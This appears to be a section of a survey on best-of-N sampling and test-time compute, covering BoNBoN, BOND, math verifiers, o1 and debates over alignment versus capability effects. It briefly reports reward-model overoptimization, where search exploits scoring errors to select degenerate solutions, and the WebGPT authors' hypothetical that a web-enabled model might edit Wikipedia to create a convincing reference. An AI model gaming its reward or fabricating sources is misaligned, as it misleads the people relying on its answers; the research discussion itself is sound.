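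### BoNBoN, variational best-of-N and BOND

BoNBoN, the method of Gui and colleagues, learns from the best and worst of n answers to each prompt. Under an exact best-of-n policy, the logarithm of the best answer's probability divided by the worst's is higher than under the baseline, on average by

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 8 this is about 18.15. BoNBoN trains the model toward that value with a squared-error loss. Used alone, this loss lets the model make both the best and worst answers less likely, as long as the worst answer's probability falls further. In practice, models trained this way shifted probability toward very long answers. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best answer.

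On Anthropic's dialogue data, a single answer from the BoNBoN model with n = 8 beat the original model's about 85% of the time. Exact best-of-8 would win 8/9 of the time, or 89%, so the model kept most of the gain. Models trained with DPO could also reach 85%, but their answers were nearly twice as long as the original model's. The same reward model ranked the training answers and scored these comparisons, so the 85% measures how well the BoNBoN model imitated selection, and people might judge the answers differently.

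Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, keep PPO but use it to train the model to match the best-of-N distribution. Before training, they sample and score baseline answers to each prompt so that they can estimate the percentile of any new answer. Raising N requires no extra samples because N is only a number in the training formula. However, 200 baseline answers are too few to tell whether a new one is in the top 1% or the top 0.1%, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the estimates in their summarization experiment.

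That experiment used OpenAI's Reddit data, a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and N = 100. A separate, larger reward model scored the results. Actual best-of-100 sampling had the highest win rate at every sampling temperature. The trained policy came closer to it than the other trained policies did. It clearly beat ordinary PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and was about equal to it at 0.75 and 1.

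The paper includes one example with scores, a post by someone who worries that she and her boyfriend have become boring:

| Method | Score of the summary | Share of best-of-N's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 3.08 | |
| PPO | 4.59 | 25% |
| Variational best-of-N | 6.79 | 61% |
| Best-of-N | 9.18 | 100% |

A single post can't establish the average loss, but the order matches the overall results.

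BOND avoids drawing many answers per prompt by repeating a small selection step. The best of two best-of-2 answers is a best-of-4 answer, so ten rounds of imitating best-of-2 would reproduce best-of-1,024 if each round were perfect. In the practical version, the model imitates the best of two answers from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of its own past weights that improves as the model does.

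Each training step uses three answers to a prompt, two from the anchor and one from the current policy. The better anchor answer is a fine-tuning example. The policy's answer gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor answers, and 0 otherwise. A median answer has a 1 in 4 chance of scoring below both, so its expected reward is −0.69, which equals the logarithm of its percentile, 0.5.

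On Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, BOND reached higher rewards at the same KL divergence than REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, at four penalty strengths. Google also used BOND for the released Gemma 1.1 models. Because BOND has no fixed N, the reward keeps rising as training continues. Developers still have to decide when to stop, because Sessa and colleagues expect too large an effective N to cause overoptimization.

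It is hard to say which of these methods works best, because each team's own method did best in its own paper. Gui and colleagues found that BoNBoN offered a much better trade-off than DPO, but in Amini and colleagues' summarization experiment, BoNBoN was competitive only at low temperatures. In Amini and colleagues' test on film reviews, variational best-of-N supplied half of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence, DPO 42%, and PPO and BoNBoN 4% each.

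### Training a policy that expects selection

A model trained to give one good answer may be poor at generating 64 candidates to choose from. Nakano and colleagues found that PPO added little to best-of-N, and suggested changing the training objective to one better suited to selection. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) does this by rewarding the model for the answer that selection returns.

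The effect is easiest to see when answers are simply right or wrong and the verifier, the model that picks the answer, never makes a mistake. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, best-of-N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. The slope of this expression shows how much a small increase in s helps:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\left[1-(1-s)^N\right] = N(1-s)^{N-1}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes s itself, so its slope is always 1. With N = 32, the incentives are very different:

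| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that best-of-32 succeeds | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 23 |
| 5% | 81% | 6.5 |
| 10% | 97% | 1.2 |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0 |

Once the model solves a problem in half of its attempts, making that solution more likely gains almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning would keep pushing the success rate toward 100%, which can crowd out other approaches. The new objective focuses on problems the model rarely solves, where a different approach might help.

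Chow and colleagues tested their methods on Gemma 2B with competition math problems. Training raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8% to 30.8%. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 attempts rose from 60.0% to 67.0%. On a programming test, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 61.6% to 67.1%.

These results suggest that, at least in math and programming, such training can avoid the loss of variety that WebGPT's researchers suspected. If training had made the attempts too similar, the share of problems solved at least once would probably not have risen. Chow and colleagues also report that the models learned to mix their best answers with more varied ones.

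This training may not solve WebGPT's other problem, which is that PPO and best-of-N used the same imperfect reward model. Chow and colleagues can train the policy on whether an answer is correct while a separate verifier selects among answers, so the policy can learn to tolerate the verifier's mistakes. WebGPT had no independent check of correctness during training. Even in math, selection remained a bottleneck. Before the new training, 60% of problems had a correct answer among the 32 attempts, but the verifier picked a correct answer for only 26.8% of them.

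InfAlign, a 2024 method by Balashankar and colleagues, targets preference-based training more directly. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes it as using a calibrated reward that takes best-of-N into account during alignment. This addresses the mismatch between training and selection. Testing whether it also preserves variety would require comparing the spread of answers before and after training.

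According to the same survey, most work as of April 2025 still added inference compute after conventional training instead of planning for it. Sriraman and Block's 2026 result on win rate gives some support to best-of-N as a training target, but a model that copies best-of-N perfectly also has the same losses from reward-model errors.

### Compute moves back into training

Training a model to imitate best-of-N moves compute from answering queries to training. Gui and colleagues kept about 107,000 training dialogues, and drawing eight answers to each would take roughly 850,000 samples. Training then took about 9 GPU-hours per model. After that, each answer needs one sample instead of eight, so the initial compute is worthwhile only if the model will answer enough queries, as with PPO.

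Training for best-of-N is different because the system still draws N answers for every user. This training uses extra compute to get better answers from the same inference compute.

None of the imitation experiments involved browsing, where the loss could be larger. Even an ideally trained model would lose any part of WebGPT's best-of-64 gain that came from lucky search results, because it runs only one session and can't choose among several.

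## Whether the results were an early trade of inference compute for quality

A system trades inference compute for quality when it does more computation for each answer and the answers improve. WebGPT made this trade with its best-of-64 system, which did 64 times as much browsing and writing as the baseline and produced answers that people preferred 68% of the time. The 2020 summarization project made the same trade whenever it selected the best of several summaries, though only in its experiments and data collection. It is less clear whether the researchers thought of their work this way, and even less clear whether it led to the systems that now use large amounts of compute on a single answer.

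### How OpenAI's researchers described the cost

Nakano and colleagues described best-of-N as a way to optimize against the reward model that needs no further training but "uses more inference-time compute". They chose N for their three main systems based on compute budget, and their scaling experiments varied the number of samples along with the amount of data and the number of parameters. They also found some benefit from reinforcement learning "when inference-time compute is more limited", so the better method depends on how much compute an operator can use per answer.

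In April 2022, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* also said that best-of-N can sometimes rival reinforcement learning, but only with more compute per answer. The post treats this compute as a drawback and is mainly about how far a system can optimize a proxy before the true objective suffers. It measures progress by KL divergence, and by that measure best-of-N looks unpromising at scale, because going from 64 samples to 4,096 takes 64 times the compute and adds only about 4.1 nats. OpenAI calls this slow growth the method's main limitation and turns to reinforcement learning for stronger optimization.

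In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues do not seem to have treated best-of-N as a way to trade inference compute for quality. They measured human preference at values of N up to 2,048, and inference compute is roughly proportional to N, so their experiment contains the data for a curve of quality against compute. But they used the data to find where ROUGE and the reward models stop being reliable. They called best-of-N inefficient, and their main results come from PPO policies that generated one summary per post. The compute they reported for the project was the 320 GPU-days of PPO training.

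Nakano and colleagues stopped at 64 samples in WebGPT, so their results don't show how much further the answers would have improved with more. They also measured how extra samples affect people's preferences, but not how they affect correctness. They scored TruthfulQA answers for truth, but tested each WebGPT model at only one value of N, and they didn't use best-of-N selection on TriviaQA.

### OpenAI's math verifiers

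Another OpenAI project did measure correctness. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) applied a very similar procedure to school arithmetic in October 2021, two months before WebGPT. Six of its twelve authors also worked on WebGPT: Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju, Jacob Hilton, Reiichiro Nakano, Christopher Hesse and John Schulman.

They built GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that each take 2 to 8 steps, and had GPT-3 models write out their solutions in ordinary language. A mistake in any step usually ruins the final answer, and a model that writes one token at a time has no built-in way to go back and correct it. The researchers therefore let the model try many times and trained a verifier, which estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Training had three steps:

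1. They fine-tuned a generator for two passes through about 7,500 training problems.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labeled each solution by whether its final answer was right.
3. They trained the verifier on these labels for one pass.

For a new problem, the system samples 100 solutions at a temperature of 0.7 and returns the one with the highest verifier score. This is best-of-100 sampling, with the verifier in place of the reward model.

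Automatic labeling made the training data easy to produce. An answer key for 7,500 problems was enough to label about 750,000 solutions, while WebGPT's final reward models were trained on about 16,000 human comparisons. The labels are imperfect because a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning still counts as correct.

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that wrote one solution. Cobbe and colleagues equate this gain to a 30-fold increase in model size. According to OpenAI's announcement, its system solved 55% of the test problems, compared with 60% for a small sample of children aged 9 to 12. Extrapolating from fine-tuning alone, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80%.

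If compute per solution is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 solutions with the 6B model takes about 3.4 times as much compute as generating one with the 175B model. Scoring them with a 6B verifier raises this to nearly 7 times. The smaller system needed less compute in pretraining, where a model with a thirtieth of the parameters takes about a thirtieth of the compute on the same data. By this arithmetic, which is not in the paper, verification reduced training compute but increased inference compute, a trade that favors a system with few users.

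The paper's "Test Time Compute" section reports results for the 6B system with different numbers of solutions per problem. Accuracy rose up to 400 solutions, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually finds incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 in most experiments because that gave most of the benefit with relatively little compute. By the formula for best-of-N, 400 samples correspond to at most 5.0 nats of KL divergence, compared with 3.2 for WebGPT's 64. If WebGPT's reward model had a similar turning point, WebGPT's experiments would have stopped well short of it.

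A vote among the highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy further. Voting worked best among the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and among about the top 30 of 3,200. With voting, a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly wins only if other high-scoring solutions reach the same answer. WebGPT couldn't easily use this protection, because two paragraphs on the same question almost never match word for word.

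As Cobbe and colleagues continued fine-tuning their generator, its accuracy with one guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses fell sharply. The model was becoming overconfident, and its attempts covered fewer approaches. Nakano and colleagues suspected this kind of loss when PPO failed to improve their best-of-N results, and Cobbe and colleagues measured it directly for supervised training. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. This supports using a smaller scoring model to save compute, an option that WebGPT's experiments on compute budgets did not test.

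### Comparing test-time compute with a larger model

By 2024, researchers were directly studying the trade of inference compute for quality. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked how a model should use a fixed amount of compute on a problem, and when that compute would have been better used for pretraining. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark.

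They compared best-of-N, their baseline, with two other ways of using the same number of samples. In beam search, a process reward model scores each step of a solution, and the system continues only the highest-scoring partial solutions. With revisions, a model fine-tuned for the purpose reads its earlier attempts and writes a new one.

Beam search did better than best-of-N with small budgets, but often did worse as the budget approached 256 samples. On the easier problems, its accuracy fell as the search grew stronger. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. Snell and colleagues attribute this to errors in the process reward model, which a stronger search exploits more thoroughly. Best-of-N showed no such decline on those problems because it is a weak optimizer, which OpenAI's post had listed as a limitation.

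Sequential revisions narrowly beat independent attempts when both used the same number of samples. But the revising model turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the system still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among its attempts. Putting all the compute into one chain of revisions worked best on easy problems, while hard problems needed several separate chains because the first approach was more likely to be wrong altogether.

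Choosing the method by each problem's difficulty let the system match or beat best-of-N with as few as a quarter of the samples, for example 64 instead of 256. This figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, for which the researchers drew 2,048 samples per problem. Until difficulty can be estimated with much less compute, the fourfold saving is only potential.

To compare test-time compute with pretraining, Snell and colleagues imagined replacing the model with one that has M times as many parameters. This multiplies both pretraining and inference compute by M. Pretraining takes about 6 operations per parameter per token and inference about 2. If the small model has the same total budget and spends the difference on inference, it can multiply its inference compute by

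$$M + 3\,(M-1)\,\frac{D_{\text{pretrain}}}{D_{\text{inference}}}$$

where the two D's are the numbers of tokens the model processes in pretraining and generates in use. The second term is the pretraining compute saved by keeping the model small. The researchers used a larger model with about 14 times as many parameters and three levels of use, which give the following allowances:

| Tokens generated in use per pretraining token | How many times its usual inference compute the small model can use |
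|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 |
| 0.79 | 63 |
| 22 | 16 |

With light use, the small model could make hundreds of attempts at each problem, and extra test-time compute generally improved results more than using a larger model did on easy and medium problems. With heavy use, or on the hardest problems, the larger model usually did better. No method of using extra test-time compute made much progress on the hardest fifth of problems.

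WebGPT's frontier corresponds to the case where models are used very heavily, because Nakano and colleagues counted only inference compute and left out pretraining. This choice may partly explain why most of their extra compute went into larger models. It also explains how Snell and colleagues could claim to be the first to show that simple test-time methods sometimes beat using the same compute for pretraining, even though WebGPT had already compared small and large models.

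### Ten thousand attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, separated two requirements of best-of-N, coverage (the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct) and the ability to find that sample. Coverage on mathematics and programming tasks kept growing as they drew up to 10,000 solutions per problem, even for small models. Gemma-2B's coverage of a set of competitive programming problems rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

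In many cases, a simple formula fitted coverage c after k attempts:

$$c \approx e^{\,a k^{b}}$$

Both a and b are negative, so the exponent shrinks toward zero and coverage approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage on MATH with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000. A curve through these two points has b of about −0.54, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides the logarithm of coverage by about 3.5. The curve would predict roughly 95% coverage at 1,000 attempts.

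The slow, regular growth is surprising at first, because the chance of failing a single problem k times in a row falls exponentially with k. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, 100 attempts almost always include a success. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines this discrepancy, which averaging over problems can explain. A test set contains some problems that the model solves once in 10 attempts, some once in 1,000 and some once in 100,000. Harder problems take more attempts to solve, and with the right mixture of difficulties the average failure rate falls as a power of k. The shape of the curve depends on the test set as well as on the model.

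Better coverage helps only if the system can recognize a correct answer. Brown and colleagues compared coverage with three ways of choosing one answer: a majority vote, best-of-N with a reward model, and a vote weighted by reward. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems:

| | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| At least one attempt is correct | 82.9% | 98.44% |
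| The chosen answer is correct, for the rule that improved most | 40.50% | 41.41% |

With a hundred times as much compute, the model found correct solutions to about 20 more problems, but the best of the three selection rules picked a correct solution for only about one more. All three rules leveled off at around 100 attempts. Lucky guesses don't explain this. The researchers read 105 of the solutions that reached the right answer on GSM8K problems and found sound reasoning in over 90%, so a better verifier would have had something to detect.

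Extra attempts helped much more where software can check the answers. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects, an open model from DeepSeek solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model also solved more bugs than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at less than a third of the price. However, for 11.3% of the bugs, the tests could give different results for the same solution, and a lucky pass is more likely when a system tries 250 times.

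These results suggest that WebGPT's N of 64 was within the useful range for a learned judge. The leveling off near 100 attempts and the math verifier's peak at 400 come from different models and tasks, so they don't give a limit for WebGPT. But all these systems relied on a learned model to choose an answer, and where researchers tested hundreds or thousands of samples, that model's accuracy eventually limited the gains.

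### Longer reasoning in o1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, uses more inference compute in a different way from best-of-N sampling. Before answering, it writes a long chain of thought, in which it can break a problem into steps, detect a mistake and try another approach. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* reports that o1's accuracy improves with both more of this training and more time spent thinking.

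Suppose a system can generate 64,000 tokens for a problem. Best-of-64 divides them into 64 separate attempts of 1,000 tokens, none of which can use what the others found. A single chain of 64,000 tokens can build on its earlier results, but it takes much longer because the model has to generate the tokens in order. The model also has to be able to use the extra length well, which reinforcement learning is meant to teach.

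OpenAI reported results for both kinds of compute on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for high school students:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one answer per problem | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 by a learned scoring function | 93% |

Choosing from 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function is best-of-N, and it removed almost three quarters of the errors that o1 made with one answer. But o1 achieved most of its improvement over GPT-4o with just one answer. The two models were also trained differently, so the 62-point gap between them isn't due only to longer thinking. OpenAI reported only one value of N for the scoring function, so the results don't show whether best-of-N was still improving at 1,000.

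Outside commentators disagreed somewhat about what o1 does when it answers. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* says it carries out an online search for the user, while *o1 a technical primer* says it uses no explicit search algorithm and has learned to search within its chain of thought. Both say reinforcement learning is central. DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1's level in early 2025, also relied on reinforcement learning with millions of samples. Attempts to reproduce o1 with explicit tree search had been less successful.

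WebGPT's use of reinforcement learning resembles o1 more closely than its best-of-64 sampling does. A browsing session is a long series of steps in which the model can see the results of its last search and adjust its approach. During PPO training, Nakano and colleagues randomly varied the maximum number of browser actions between 20 and 100. They did not report whether answers improved as this limit rose, though they had most of what they needed to test it. That experiment would have measured a trade of inference compute for quality similar to the one o1 makes.

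The comparison is limited because WebGPT's policy had no memory of earlier steps except a written summary, and its reward came from a model of human preference. Rewards in mathematics and programming are much harder to exploit, so reinforcement learning can run for longer before the policy learns to exploit them. In 2021, best-of-N was the safer way to use more compute because the available reward signal became unreliable under heavy optimization.

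### Selection in systems of 2025 and 2026

With reasoning models, selection is now often an extra layer that developers add when they want the best possible score. For example, when Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported 84.8% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a learned scoring model. Each sample could contain up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Anthropic presented this as research and did not include the parallel sampling in the released product.

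Selection also takes place during training. R1's reinforcement learning algorithm draws a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. DeepSeek later filtered the model's answers and used those it kept for another round of fine-tuning.

The quality of the scoring model remains a problem. Snell and colleagues first tried training their process reward model on a public set of human labels for GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N could easily exploit the resulting model, probably because the solutions it scored came from PaLM 2 and differed from GPT-4's. Because a reward model trained on one policy's answers often misjudges another's, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) proposes that the best way to divide test-time compute should depend on the reward model as well as on the problem. Nakano and colleagues had suggested a similar mismatch as a reason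 for PPO's weak results in WebGPT.

Developers rarely disclose how many candidates a commercial system samples for each answer, so outsiders cannot tell how common it is for these systems to select an answer from several that users never see. Best-of-N sampling is still a standard baseline in research.

### Who cited whom

Later papers on test-time compute mostly cite the math verifiers, which is some evidence that neither WebGPT nor the summarization project started that work. Snell and colleagues call best-of-N the simplest and best-studied way to use test-time compute, and credit it to Cobbe and colleagues and to *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's 2023 follow-up on scoring individual steps. They don't cite WebGPT, the summarization project, or the study of overoptimization by Gao and colleagues. Brown and colleagues also cite the math verifiers in their review of repeated sampling,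 and don't discuss WebGPT or the summarization project there. The only early OpenAI preference work they cite is the 2017 paper on video clips, as a source for reward models.

The math paper by Cobbe and colleagues cites a 2020 storytelling system by Nichols and colleagues, which sampled several continuations of a story and ranked them with a model of human preferences. It also cites concurrent work by Shen and colleagues that ranked solutions to math problems. It doesn't cite the summarization paper, although that paper came from the same company a year earlier. WebGPT cites the summarization paper but not the math paper.

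The citations trace two lines of work, one from summarization to WebGPT and then to the study of overoptimization, and another from the math verifiers to the 2024 research on test-time compute. But six people worked on both WebGPT and the verifiers at about the same time, and colleagues can share ideas and code without citing each other. Influence between the two 2021 projects is therefore likely, but the overlap doesn't show which way it went.

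The basic idea also had older sources. Speech recognition and machine translation systems had long reranked lists of candidate outputs, and game programs had searched before each move. Anyone familiar with these could have come up with best-of-N for language models without reading either preference paper. The storytelling system and the work by Shen and colleagues suggest that several groups did so around the same time.

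The evidence is even weaker for o1, because OpenAI has published too little about its training to trace the ideas behind it. What is public points to reinforcement learning. WebGPT and the summarization project gave OpenAI experience in training language models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, so they may have contributed more to o1 through PPO than through best-of-N, even though best-of-N performed better in WebGPT.

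### Alignment aims and capability effects

Both teams presented their preference projects as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were motivated partly by longer-term concerns about misaligned AI. Mistakes in a summary are easy to spot and do little harm, but the researchers expected more powerful systems to make subtler and more dangerous mistakes.

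WebGPT's main alignment aim was truthfulness. Nakano and colleagues had the model collect references because people can check a claim against a source more easily than they can research it themselves. They recognized that this also rewards a model for choosing sources that labelers find convincing, and suggested using debate to address this by training models to find evidence both for and against a claim. They credit Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, who both worked on alignment, with suggesting the project. They also discussed the danger of giving a model live access to the web. If it could fill in forms, for example, it might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference. They judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low, but wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher burden of proof.

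The research had aims besides alignment. The WebGPT paper opens with the problem of answering questions at length and the prospect that such systems could become a main way for people to learn about the world. The math project had a different emphasis, with OpenAI introducing its verifiers as progress on "key challenges in developing more general AI". The project's method was nearly the same as WebGPT's, so the researchers' aims are weak evidence of what best-of-N would be useful for. In later work on overoptimization, Gao and colleagues returned to alignment, hoping to help avoid "dangerous misalignment of future AI systems".

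People concerned about AI risk have argued over whether this research advanced capabilities more than safety. Jacob Hilton, one of WebGPT's four leaders, responded to wider criticism of his employer in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022). He rejected the claim that OpenAI was not working on alignment methods for more powerful systems, but agreed that most of its researchers worked on capabilities. In the discussion that followed, he said his motives for WebGPT were truthfulness and better human oversight. Critics did not think good motives settled the matter. One objection was that nobody at OpenAI had publicly explained why human feedback, even with AI helping the judges, would be enough to train very capable systems safely.

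Christiano, a co-author of the summarization paper, defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers needed to get this simple method working before they could study harder alignment problems, such as supervising a system whose work people can't evaluate. He thought the research had little effect on the pace of AI development, because imitating human examples already worked nearly as well for commercial purposes and others would have developed RLHF anyway as human feedback became more valuable. He also argued that holding it back might have hidden what models could do and led to a more sudden advance later. But he did not treat every improvement in RLHF as progress on alignment.

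Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In their view, human feedback turned language models that were awkward to use into popular products like ChatGPT, which attracted investment and intensified competition between companies. The disagreement is mainly about how long other developers would have taken to find the same methods. The research changed little if they needed only months, but it could have mattered a great deal if they needed several years.

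In WebGPT, best-of-64 sampling raised the imitation-trained model's preference rate against the demonstrators from an estimated 37% to 56%, which is some evidence against the claim that imitation was nearly as good. But generating 64 samples per answer would have made it expensive as a product. ChatGPT's developers used reinforcement learning, which needs no extra compute per answer.

The argument that others would have found the method anyway is stronger for best-of-N than for RLHF as a whole, because best-of-N needs no new training algorithm and other groups were already ranking sampled stories and math solutions. Christiano and his critics debated human feedback in general, and neither side estimated how much best-of-N contributed on its own.
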